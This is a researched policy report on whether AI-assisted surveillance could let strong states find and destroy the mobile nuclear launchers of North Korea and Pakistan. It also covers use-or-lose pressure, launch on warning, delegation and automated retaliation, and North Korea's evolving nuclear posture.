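Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar, argues that the hider has an advantage in testing. A state knows its own launchers, so it can simulate attacks on them and test countermeasures, while the attacker must plan without knowing how the other side will respond. Lin (2025) makes this point in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of RAND researcher Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

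That advantage is smaller for a poor state facing the United States. North Korea can check whether its nets hide a launcher from a commercial satellite but not from a secret American one. A realistic test requires both the hider's countermeasures and the attacker's sensors and software, and neither side has both. The results with printed decals illustrate the hider's problem, since a pattern optimised against one model may do little against another.

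A long conventional war would let both sides learn from their mistakes, but Fetter and Sankaran think this is unlikely in the run-up to a nuclear war. The campaigns against Iran presumably gave American and Israeli analysts useful practice, though Iranian crews have different vehicles, terrain and orders from North Korean ones. North Korea could study the same campaigns to learn which hiding methods failed.

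Li reached a similar conclusion about China and the United States in 2007. He doubted that American radar satellites could track launchers whose crews used fairly simple countermeasures, but he thought the American arsenal was large enough to destroy about 20 launchers if the United States had located them. He therefore advised both governments not to be completely confident. The attacker's doubt helps deter him, but it does not reassure the hider, who can't tell how doubtful the attacker is.

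### Could a large lead in AI make a disarming strike possible?

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could help the side that seeks. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. He uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can always afford to add missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the other side still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, so the leading country could build radar satellites, accurate missiles and interceptors together.

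Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving. At the two launch companies he examined, production took 31% to 51% of spending, and research, administration and sales took the rest. Even if AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Some of that fall in production costs is plausible. Pimpale points out that a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

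Cheaper hardware would help India against Pakistan more than it would help the United States against North Korea. The United States can already afford hundreds of satellites, and its main difficulty is that North Korea hides its launchers where satellites can't see them. If prices fell tenfold, India could buy about 500 surveillance satellites for the cost of the 52 it plans, enough to close many of the gaps in coverage that now protect Pakistan's launchers. Cheap interceptors would help either attacker, because missing a few launchers is less dangerous if defences can stop a few missiles.

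Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views of much more capable AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Geist expects AI to improve deception instead. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) had already argued that technologies of misdirection were winning. Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, says combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

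According to Lin, Geist gives two reasons why more data and computing power may not reveal the launchers. Some of the data may be wrong or planted, and the attacker can't use the same doubtful data to decide which parts to trust. The computation may also grow faster than any computer can handle, because each new report has to fit with all the others. Lin notes that this second argument concerns the worst case, and that approximate answers are often much easier to compute. A search for ten very large launchers on a few North Korean roads is probably far from the worst case.

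Missing or false data would limit even a perfect computer. If a launcher entered one of five similar tunnels while no sensor was watching, the best program could only give each tunnel a 20% chance. Lin quotes a 1996 prediction by the US Air Force chief of staff that, within the first quarter of the 21st century, it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Just after that period ended, the United States and Israel disagreed on how many Iranian launchers they had destroyed.

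Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Lalwani discussed on 80,000 Hours whether AI would end nuclear deterrence. They accept that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker must search, partly because governments already have many images of mobile launchers. But an attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon at about the same time, without rehearsing, while the defender used cheap countermeasures. Armed forces would also need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's weapons with complete certainty.

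Their assessment is more reassuring for Russia and China than for North Korea and Pakistan. Much of the difficulty they describe comes from having to destroy submarines, silos and mobile launchers at once. The two smaller states have no operational missile submarines, so an attacker could concentrate on launchers, air bases and warhead stores. The doubts about testing and about whether a leader would trust the software would still apply.

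### What better AI could and could not change

The limits that AI could remove are mostly in analysis. It could examine every image, connect faint clues from many sources and plan new attacks within seconds. It could also do much of the engineering work on new sensors. But even with AI, optical satellites couldn't see through cloud, and no satellite could see through a mountain. Software can filter some ground clutter out of radar data, but a slow truck is still hard to detect with a small antenna. Someone would also still have to build and launch any new satellites.

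Flight time also limits how much AI can help the attacker. An attacker whose missiles land 20 minutes after the last sighting needs about 20 nuclear warheads to cover the area a launcher could have reached. If analysis and decision took half of that time and AI made both instantaneous, the attacker would need about five. Faster analysis could not reduce the number further. That would require a faster missile, or one that a sensor could guide onto the launcher during the missile's flight.

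Despite these limits, AI could catch the hider by surprise if it improves faster than the hider can adapt. Winter-Levy expects the greatest danger when this happens, particularly if the improvement comes from software that analyses data the attacker already collects. Other countries would see hundreds of new satellites being launched and have time to respond, but they might not notice a better algorithm running on existing computers. North Korea, for example, could track every satellite that passed overhead and still not know that its camouflage nets had stopped working.

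## Why might fear of a disarming strike lead to early or less controlled nuclear use?

A government that can't tell whether its launchers are still hidden may conclude in a crisis that it should fire them before it loses them. Strategists call this incentive *use-or-lose pressure*, and it can build up on both sides at once. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side worries that the other will strike first out of fear.

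In a simple model, two governments each see a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each knows that fear makes the other more likely to attack. If each percentage point of fear adds half a point to the chance of attack, the total chance *q* satisfies *q* = 5% + 0.5*q*, so *q* is 10%. If each point adds nine-tenths of a point, *q* is 50%, ten times the original figure, even though neither side has any new quarrel with the other.

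### When does firing first pay?

Even a 50% chance of attack may not make firing first worthwhile, because the enemy will retaliate. Let *a* be the cost of first use to the state, including that retaliation. If the state waits, it loses nothing when no attack comes and *b* when one does. The expected cost of waiting is *qb*, so first use pays only when

*q* > *a*/*b*.

With *a* = 80 and *b* = 100, a leader would have to be more than 80% sure that an attack was coming.

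Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a threshold of the same form for the United States and the Soviet Union and called it the "critical risk". He noted that vulnerable forces can lower the enemy's critical risk, because they make it much better for the enemy to strike first than to be struck. Submarines and mobile missiles raise the enemy's critical risk, because they can retaliate but add little to their owner's ability to strike first.

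A state's critical risk, the probability of being attacked above which it would rather strike first, falls when its enemy gets better at finding its launchers. Suppose an attack would do the state 85 units of harm when it can count on many launchers surviving, perhaps because the survivors would give it something to bargain with. The threshold is then 94%. If better tracking raises the harm to 100, the threshold drops to 80%. That makes a crisis more dangerous, but a leader would still need to be nearly certain that an attack was coming.

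First use would be very harmful to North Korea and Pakistan because neither could disarm its enemy by firing first. They could hit airfields, ports and troops, which might weaken the coming attack, but the United States would keep nearly all its nuclear weapons and India would keep many. If an enemy destroyed their launchers with conventional weapons and then stopped, the harm to the state might be 50. If the harm from first use were 80, even a certain attack would not justify firing. Vulnerable launchers are therefore much more dangerous when leaders expect the attack to end with their own overthrow or death.

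The result changes if a leader thinks that limited first use could stop the war. He might consider firing one warhead at invading troops or over the sea. Suppose this would cost his state 10 if the enemy backed down and 100 if it replied with a full nuclear attack, and he puts the chance of a full reply at 25%. His expected cost is then

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5,

so he needs to be only about 33% sure of an attack. If he puts the chance of a full reply at 50%, the threshold rises to 55%. His decision therefore depends heavily on a guess about the enemy's reaction, which he would have to make under great stress.

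First use also becomes the better choice if a leader believes war is certain (*q* is 100%) and expects striking first to be less bad than being attacked, even if both would be catastrophic. A conventional war could produce this belief, because a leader whose launchers are already under attack no longer has to predict whether war will come. He also has less reason to delay. In peacetime, a leader who waits can still launch his missiles later, but in wartime he can launch fewer of them as the enemy destroys launchers.

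### Six responses to vulnerability

Firing first is only one response, and probably the least attractive. The table compares it with five others.

| Response | What it requires | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Early use | Weapons ready to fire, and a belief that war is certain or that limited use will stop it | Brings on the nuclear war the state feared |
| Launch on warning | Reliable sensors, missiles ready within minutes and leaders always on call | A false alarm could start a war |
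| Delegation | Complete weapons and the means to fire them in commanders' hands | Unauthorised or mistaken launch |
| Automated retaliation | Sensors across the country and protected communications | Faults, hacking and less time for people to step in |
| Early dispersal | Trained crews, supplies and hiding places | The enemy may take it for preparation to attack |
| More launchers | Money, warheads and years of work | Arms racing and more weapons to guard |

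The first four measures raise the risk of early or less controlled nuclear use. Dispersal is risky mainly in a crisis. Adding launchers takes too long to help in a crisis, but it reduces the need for the other measures.

### Launch on warning with only minutes to spare

A state that launches on warning fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's weapons land, so its missiles don't have to survive the attack. Its sensors have to detect the attack, someone has to confirm it, a leader has to decide whether to launch, and the order has to reach crews whose missiles are ready.

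China is developing this capability. According to the Arms Control Association, a Pentagon report revealed that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which indicated that it could rapidly launch a group of them from silos. China has some advantages that North Korea and Pakistan lack. Its silo missiles don't have to be driven into position or raised before launch, and an American intercontinental missile would take at least 20 minutes to arrive.

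A ballistic missile fired from 300 km away arrives in about four minutes. Neither North Korea nor Pakistan is publicly known to have satellites that detect launches, so they would have to rely mainly on radar, which can detect a missile only once it rises above the horizon. Low-flying weapons give even less warning. A ground-level radar can detect a cruise missile flying at 50 metres only when it is about 25 km away, and at 900 km/h the missile covers that distance in under two minutes. Stealth aircraft or saboteurs might give no warning.

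Four minutes is also too short to prepare most mobile missiles, whose crews may need half an hour. To launch on warning, North Korea or Pakistan would have to keep some missiles raised and armed, which would make them easier to find. Pakistan would first have to stop storing its warheads separately from its missiles. A radar operator can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, so either state might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

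False alarms are a further problem. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given amount of money, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. Suppose a system detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the hours when no attack is coming. A leader who thought the chance of attack in a given hour was 0.1% should raise that estimate to only about 9% after an alarm. But if a crisis had already raised his estimate to 4%, the same alarm should raise it to 80%, the threshold in the earlier example.

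The judgement of the people on duty matters a great deal. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount this incident in *Out of the Loop* and warn that an officer who trusts a more modern system too much might decide differently.

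Mobile missiles can respond to a warning more safely by driving away. Even a few minutes' driving takes a launcher well clear of a conventional missile aimed at its old position. The crew would have to be in the cab with the engine ready, but a false alarm would waste only some diesel. This is close to what Schelling wanted in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Driving away doesn't help if the enemy has collapsed the tunnel entrance or has a drone overhead that can follow the launcher.

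### Delegation

Delegating launch authority addresses a different weakness, the loss of leaders or their communications. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. If commanders have this authority, an enemy who kills the leader can't be sure of preventing retaliation. But the commanders must also have complete weapons and be able to fire them without a further code from headquarters.

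Every extra person with the power to fire nuclear weapons adds a chance of error. If 20 commanders each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly firing during a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 18%. A commander in the field also sees only part of the war, so he may think the whole country is falling when enemy troops are about to overrun his unit.

A government can reduce this risk by delegating launch authority only if contact with headquarters is lost. But launchers stay silent to avoid radio interception, and a crew that hears nothing can't easily tell whether headquarters has been destroyed, is being jammed or is keeping quiet. Regular messages to the crews would help, but the enemy might stop them by bombing a transmitter and accidentally trigger the delegation.

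### Automated retaliation

The best-known system of this kind is Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once it was switched on, its sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it did not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

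A retaliation system that relies on sensors to detect an attack would be a poor fit for North Korea or Pakistan, because an enemy might destroy much of their missile force with conventional weapons. Sensors that detected only nuclear explosions would miss such an attack, but making them respond to ordinary bombs could trigger the system in any war. The equipment would also have to cover the country and survive the first strikes.

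Frightened leaders might still want to automate launch decisions. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a war game, run by a researcher named Schneider, in which players feared losing control of their nuclear forces. Some gave launch authority to officers at missile sites, and in many games players wanted algorithms to decide on retaliation. They seldom explained how this would work, and the game was deliberately short and stressful, so their choices reflect impulse more than planning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, partly because there is so little data to train them on and enemies could try to deceive them.

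China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, and American and Chinese experts proposed safeguards that build on that endorsement in September 2026, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). North Korea and Pakistan are not parties to the Biden-Xi understanding.

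A state might also automate to make its threats more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argued that an aggressor could find this tempting. An opponent may doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but a computer has no fear of retaliation. The article draws on their survey experiments, published in January as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

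The experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia. In one version President Putin would decide whether to fire, and in another an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear attack by 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental one by 13 points.

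The results for 117 British members of parliament were weaker. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions and did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely, but they were about nine percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The August article's general claim that automated threats were more credible therefore fits the public's results better than the MPs'.

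These experiments tested how people respond to blackmail by a large nuclear power, not whether a state that fears losing its launchers would automate. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on. North Korea or Pakistan would have to convince its enemies that its own system was on, and proving it might reveal how to disable the system.

### Early dispersal and more launchers

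Dispersing launchers early gets them out of known garrisons but may make the crisis worse. Bracken warns that a full dispersal could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, and could lead other countries to put their forces on alert. Fitting warheads to the missiles would be a further step, and modern sensors are increasingly likely to detect it.

A government may also disperse missiles to show resolve. It might move only a few, or send out missiles without warheads, and expect the enemy to notice. Bracken thinks no president's staff could be expected to interpret such moves correctly under the time pressure of a nuclear crisis. Better tracking could make this even harder, because the attacker would see more of the launchers leave. Regular exercises would make a dispersal look less alarming.

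Building more launchers is slower but reduces the pressure to fire. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, going from 20 launchers to 40 cuts the chance that none survives from 12% to 1.5%. Schelling argued that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for disarmament, because a larger force that is harder to destroy may be safer for both sides.

Bracken thinks countries will most likely respond to better tracking by adding nuclear missiles. He expects that efforts to cap small arsenals at a minimum level would soon be abandoned. Pakistan would also have to protect more sites from militants if it had more warheads. The enemy may respond by buying more sensors and weapons, but an arms race at least gives both governments time to think.

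### Has use-or-lose pressure led to use?

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although several have feared for their arsenals. After its border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China faced nuclear threats while its own force was small and vulnerable, but it did not use nuclear weapons. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, reports that China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before a proof test, and that its military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. The danger of a Soviet nuclear strike may have been smaller than it looked. Perkovich (2026) quotes the historian Michael Gerson, who found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered one and concluded that its threats were probably meant to push China into negotiations.

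The Soviet Union had similar fears in the early 1980s. It used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it selective data that tended to confirm Soviet suspicions. In 1983, these fears led it to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The alert was dangerous but did not lead to nuclear use. If Long and Green are right that American intelligence could track many Soviet mobile missiles, the Soviet force was also more vulnerable than most people thought. But Soviet leaders may not have known this, so their restraint is weak evidence of how leaders behave when they know their forces are vulnerable.

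*Politically unthinkable* criticises nuclear-use scenarios for neglecting this record. A scenario should explain how leaders decided to use nuclear weapons and why they no longer found that option unattractive. Many use-or-lose scenarios omit this explanation and treat the vulnerability of missiles as a sufficient motive. The decision rule supports the criticism, because the consequences of first use are so severe that leaders need a strong reason to expect an attack before choosing it.

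However, the record can't rule out a small but serious risk. If there had been a 1% chance of nuclear use each year since 1945, there would still be a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without it. Some crises also came close to nuclear use. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn’t Matter* (2026) examines four and concludes that in at least one, whether nuclear weapons were used depended on one person's judgement. The record is therefore more reassuring about deliberate decisions by national leaders than about delegation and false alarms.

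### Should stronger states seek damage limitation?

The United States could reduce North Korea's fear by giving up the ability to destroy its launchers, but it would then have less protection if a war began. Supporters of damage limitation cite this protection first, and they also expect it to help in a crisis. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with nuclear superiority can accept more risk than its opponent because it would suffer less in a war. An American promise to defend South Korea is more believable if North Korea could destroy fewer American cities in retaliation.

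The Stimson Center disputes the claim about crises, finding that the leaders who faced nuclear decisions saw superiority as irrelevant at best and as a source of dangerous pressure at worst. Schwartz and Horowitz also note that other scholars question the evidence for Kroenig's theory. The better argument for damage limitation is that it would save lives once a war had started, and these criticisms do not settle whether it would.

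Ellsberg identified the main drawback in 1960, when he considered a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet attack could easily destroy them. But they would improve an American first strike, so the Soviet Union would have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. Sensors and weapons that can find mobile launchers have a similar effect on their owner's enemies, although, unlike those missiles, they may also be useful after the enemy has fired.

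The ability to destroy most of a small nuclear state's warheads may not reduce the expected number fired if fear of such an attack makes that state more likely to fire early. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war in which the state fires 20 warheads, so the expected number fired is 0.2. If a stronger state could destroy 18 of the 20 first, and nothing else changed, the expected number would fall to 0.02. But if fear of such an attack added a 0.9% chance that the small state would fire all 20 early, the expected number would return to 0.2.

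Supporters of damage limitation would reply that the added risk is much smaller than that, because firing first would be suicidal. Critics would answer that the estimate of 18 destroyed warheads is too optimistic, given how many launchers escaped in past wars. The case for damage limitation is stronger against North Korea than against China, which can afford to keep adding missiles. But a state that can't easily add survivable launchers may rely more on delegation or early use, so the danger is also greater with North Korea.

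### Do hunted states fear AI?

The best public evidence comes from China. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials for an article published on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, the main concern is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

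Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If the attacking missile took 20 minutes to arrive, this would shrink the area a launcher could reach before impact by about 60% to 80%. But the researchers were describing a possible future capability, and an American president could still take longer to decide than the software needs.

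Some of the studies look beyond the search for launchers and consider how AI could help Chinese missiles get past defences, and two military institutes examined the danger of AI amplifying false data. Errors by American software could also frighten China. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relays a CNN report that the United States nearly attacked a Chinese ship it believed was carrying nuclear weapons components.

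The review is good evidence that Chinese researchers worry about AI, but weaker evidence about China's leaders. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review covers civilian as well as military studies and includes no official statement from Beijing. The review doesn't show that AI can already find hidden or mobile Chinese missiles. Researchers may exaggerate a threat out of caution or to win funding. In 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts overestimated American military AI, and compared their concerns to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap".

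AI is also unlikely to have started China's build-up. Zhang attributes the expansion above all to fears that American counterforce weapons and missile defences threatened the survival of China's force, but he dates the decision on its size to the military reforms of 2015–16. The arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620, and China has built some 320 silos. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts more weight on politics, reporting that Chinese leaders see the core problem with the United States as its unwillingness to accept their political system and coexist with it. Both explanations may be right, since a state is more likely to worry about an enemy's sensors if it thinks the enemy wants to overthrow it.

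North Korea and Pakistan may not share China's fears. The smaller states have more reason to worry, but they may know less about the technology, and neither has published as much military research that outsiders can review. In 2020 Bracken thought both had been slow to recognise the threat from better tracking, although he expected them to understand it eventually. China could also respond by building hundreds of silos and a larger submarine force, which neither of the smaller states can afford.

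## Has this fear changed North Korea's nuclear posture?

North Korea publishes laws and threats about its nuclear weapons but little research that would explain them, so analysts have to infer its motives from what it does and when. It may fear losing its launchers. It may also fear losing its leaders, expect to lose a conventional war, or want to coerce South Korea and the United States. These motives often lead to the same policy. For example, a government would build more launchers if it worried about losing them or wanted to fire larger salvos.

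The table gives rough judgements of how well each motive explains the main changes since 2022.

| Date | Change | Fear for launchers | Fear for leaders | Conventional weakness | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Law permitting nuclear first use | Partly | Well | Well | Partly |
| 2020s | Exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korea | Partly | Poorly | Well | Well |
| Since 2024 | Many more launchers | Partly | Poorly | Well | Partly |
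| March 2026 | Constitution lets Kim delegate nuclear use | Partly | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| November 2026 | Kim's call for wider use of tactical nuclear weapons | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Well |

North Korea relied on mobile launchers before any of these changes. Van Diepen (2026) explains in *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* that its nuclear force began in the early 1990s entirely on road-mobile missiles. It already had a large force of them for conventional war, while its air force and navy were obsolescent. Its use of mobile launchers is therefore not, by itself, a sign that it is reacting to modern sensors.

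### South Korea's plan to strike first

In 2012 South Korea announced Kill Chain, its plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, along with a missile defence system. After the North's fifth nuclear test, in September 2016, South Korea added a plan to retaliate against the North's leaders and military headquarters. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, *International Security*, 2021) explains the strategy as insurance in case the United States abandons South Korea. Planned spending on these forces rose from $7.1 billion in the defence plan for 2016–20 to $27.9 billion in the plan for 2020–24.

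Bowers and Hiim doubt that South Korea could carry out the plan without American help. South Korea could not tell which missiles were nuclear, so it would probably have to attack all of them. South Korean lawmakers have spoken of as many as 200 North Korean launchers. Bowers and Hiim calculate that South Korea's F-15K aircraft could deliver 86 cruise missiles in a first strike. One missile from each of its 60 ground launchers would bring the total to 146, too few for 200 launchers even if every missile hit. Ships and submarines would add some, but perhaps only 30% of the fleet can be deployed at any one time. According to a South Korean news report, the South's planned missile force could in theory destroy 70% of the North's missiles and long-range artillery within 24 hours. If that share applied to the launchers, 60 would survive the first day.

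South Korea also has less time than it planned for. The original plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher, but in 2018 an American general said North Korea could launch in about 12. Bowers and Hiim thought the Project 425 satellites might give South Korea full, real-time coverage. The satellites are now in orbit and observe the North about every two hours. If a crew came out for 12 minutes at a random time, a satellite would have about a 10% chance of passing while it was out. At the 30-minute interval that South Korea plans for the early 2030s, the chance would be 40%. Drones and American satellites would raise these chances.

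Even a plan that would probably fail can deter, because North Korean leaders can't be certain it will fail. Bowers and Hiim call the threat "minimally credible". They also expect the threat to make a crisis more dangerous. South Korea intends to strike only if an attack is imminent, but North Korean leaders may fear that it will misread their intentions. Missiles cross the peninsula in minutes, so both governments would have to decide quickly. Strikes on hundreds of military targets would look like the start of an all-out war, whatever South Korea said about its aims. The threat to kill the North's leaders also gives them less reason to show restraint, and they might avoid negotiating in case a call revealed where they were.

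Bowers and Hiim accept that firing first would bring devastating American retaliation, but they think leaders who were convinced that a disarming and regime-ending strike was coming might still do it. Such leaders could use short-range missiles against South Korea and hold back the long-range ones to deter the United States.

The article is more convincing about incentives than about what North Korea has done in response. Its main evidence is the missile tests since 2016, in which North Korea launched several missiles at once, used different trajectories and fired from fully mobile launchers. Large salvos and varied trajectories help against missile defences but don't hide a launcher. Mobile launches and shorter preparation times are a more direct answer to Kill Chain, although they would be useful in any war. Panda (2023), in *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals*, also finds that the two Koreas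 have sped up their build-ups in reaction to each other's missiles.

### The 2022 law and pre-emption

In April 2022 Kim Jong Un gave his nuclear weapons two missions, to deter an attack and to repel one if deterrence failed. A law passed that September made this official policy. One clause permits nuclear use when North Korea thinks a deadly attack on its main strategic targets is "on the horizon" (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Missile bases could count as such targets, so this clause may partly reflect fear for the launchers.

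The other conditions relate more to the leadership and conventional war. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists an actual or imminent attack on the nuclear command, a need to seize the initiative in a war, and a catastrophic threat to the state's existence. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers Kim's command of the force, plainly in response to threats against the leadership. The condition about seizing the initiative suggests that North Korea does not expect to win a conventional war.

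The law was less of a change than it seemed. Davenport finds the central tenets of North Korean strategy unchanged since 2013. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, a paper from the South Korean diplomatic research institute IFANS, also finds little new in the law, but argues that it opened the way to nuclear first use in a conventional war. The paper says North Korea also had a political motive, because it wants other countries to accept it permanently as a nuclear state.

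North Korean officials have also talked for several years about pre-empting an enemy's pre-emptive strike. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces*, published in March 2026, attributes much of this talk to the threats South Korea has openly made against the North's leaders since at least 2016. South Korea advertises its plan to retaliate against those leaders together with Kill Chain, which threatens launchers, so it is hard to separate their effects.

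### More launchers and nuclear exercises

Kim has prioritized adding launchers since at least January 2024, according to 38 North. That was before Israel and the United States began their campaigns against Iran in 2025 and 2026, so Iranian losses cannot have prompted the decision. The launchers added since then help hide the nuclear-armed ones, but Van Diepen expects most of the new missiles to be conventional. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have also shown how quickly armies use up missiles, and North Korea has been supporting Russia's war.

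If Kim thought that trucks had become too easy to find, he might move his nuclear weapons off them. North Korea has taken some steps in that direction. It began putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships in 2023 and gave its air force a nuclear role in November 2025, though initially with ground-launched missiles. Van Diepen nevertheless expects most of the force to stay on road-mobile launchers. In July 2026, after the campaign against Iran, he still called them "highly survivable" once dispersed. Kim may share that confidence, or he may lack a better option, because submarines that could threaten the American mainland are probably years away.

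North Korea also regularly practises nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, interprets these exercises as preparation for coercion and for fighting a nuclear war. In his account, the long-range missiles are meant to make the United States hesitate to intervene, while the tactical weapons put pressure on South Korea. The targets fit this reading, but they would also make sense for a government worried about its launchers, because the aircraft that would hunt the launchers fly from those airbases. The exercises also train crews to authenticate orders and handle warheads, which would help them fire before an attacker reached them.

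### What might North Korea learn from Iran?

North Korea condemned the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 but did not follow up with its usual stream of threats. Oh Gyeong-seob, an analyst at a state-funded institute in Seoul, thought Pyongyang wanted to keep talks with Washington possible, according to The Korea Times' *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as ‘much more real’*. Analysts in Seoul focused on the danger to Kim himself, citing the strikes on Iran's leaders and the American capture of Venezuela's president in January.

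Israel and the United States claimed to have destroyed hundreds of Iranian launchers, and 38 North expects North Korea to review how it operates its own. One likely response is to spread them among many smaller bunkers, so that an enemy would have to find and hit each one. 38 North also expects more decoys and more launchers. These are forecasts, and as of March 2026 North Korea had not commented publicly on what it was learning from the war.

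The most worrying forecast is that North Korea will disperse its launchers earlier. The United States spent about a month moving ships and aircraft to the Middle East before it attacked Iran, and would probably need a similar build-up against North Korea. Kim could therefore disperse his launchers when reinforcements began to arrive. The United States or South Korea might see this as escalation and raise the readiness of their own forces, which would seem to confirm Kim's fears. He already tends to treat American exercises in the region as possible cover for an attack, so he might disperse his launchers even when nobody was planning to attack.

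A month in the field would also expose the launchers for longer. A searcher with a 2% chance of finding a given launcher each day would have a 45% chance of finding it at least once in 30 days, although he might lose it again when it moved. Kim would have another reason not to wait because, as 38 North points out, any attack would have a better chance before the American reinforcements were in place.

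Benjamin Young draws a different lesson in the Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War*, published in May 2026. He stresses that Iran dispersed its launchers and underground depots widely enough to keep the attackers from destroying them all, so North Korea's investment in tunnels and mobile missiles looks sound. Even so, he thinks the war may lead Kim to use nuclear weapons sooner.

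These two claims seem to conflict, because a leader who expects his launchers to survive has less reason to fire them early. Young's argument makes more sense if it is about Kim's personal survival. Iran kept fighting after the attackers killed its supreme leader, because its institutions and regional commanders could act without him. North Korea has no comparable institutions, so Kim might treat the start of an air campaign as a threat to the whole state. Young also expects Kim to conclude that Iran was vulnerable because it had no nuclear weapons, which is a reason to keep his own but not, by itself, to use them early.

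An attack on Kim could also fail. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that Iran's government survived even though the attackers had unprecedented intelligence on its leaders' locations. He thinks American intelligence on Kim would almost certainly be worse. Kim may therefore be harder to kill than Iran's leaders were, but his death would do more damage to his state.

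Kim's most recent statement is more about using nuclear weapons than protecting them. On 26 November state media reported that he wanted tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains for different missions" (The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*). He cited their value in modern warfare and the border with "the most dangerous enemy state", apparently meaning South Korea (Inquisitr's *Kim Jong-un calls for tactical nuclear weapons use 'across multiple domains'* (2026)). Neither outlet reported survivability as a reason, although spreading the weapons among more kinds of launcher would make them harder to destroy.

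### Does North Korea cite AI or surveillance?

Neither the clauses of the 2022 law that Davenport and CSIS quote nor Kim's reported remarks of November 2026 refer to AI or surveillance. This is only weak evidence that he is unconcerned, because state media publish far more than these few passages and a government gains little by announcing that an enemy might be able to see its launchers.

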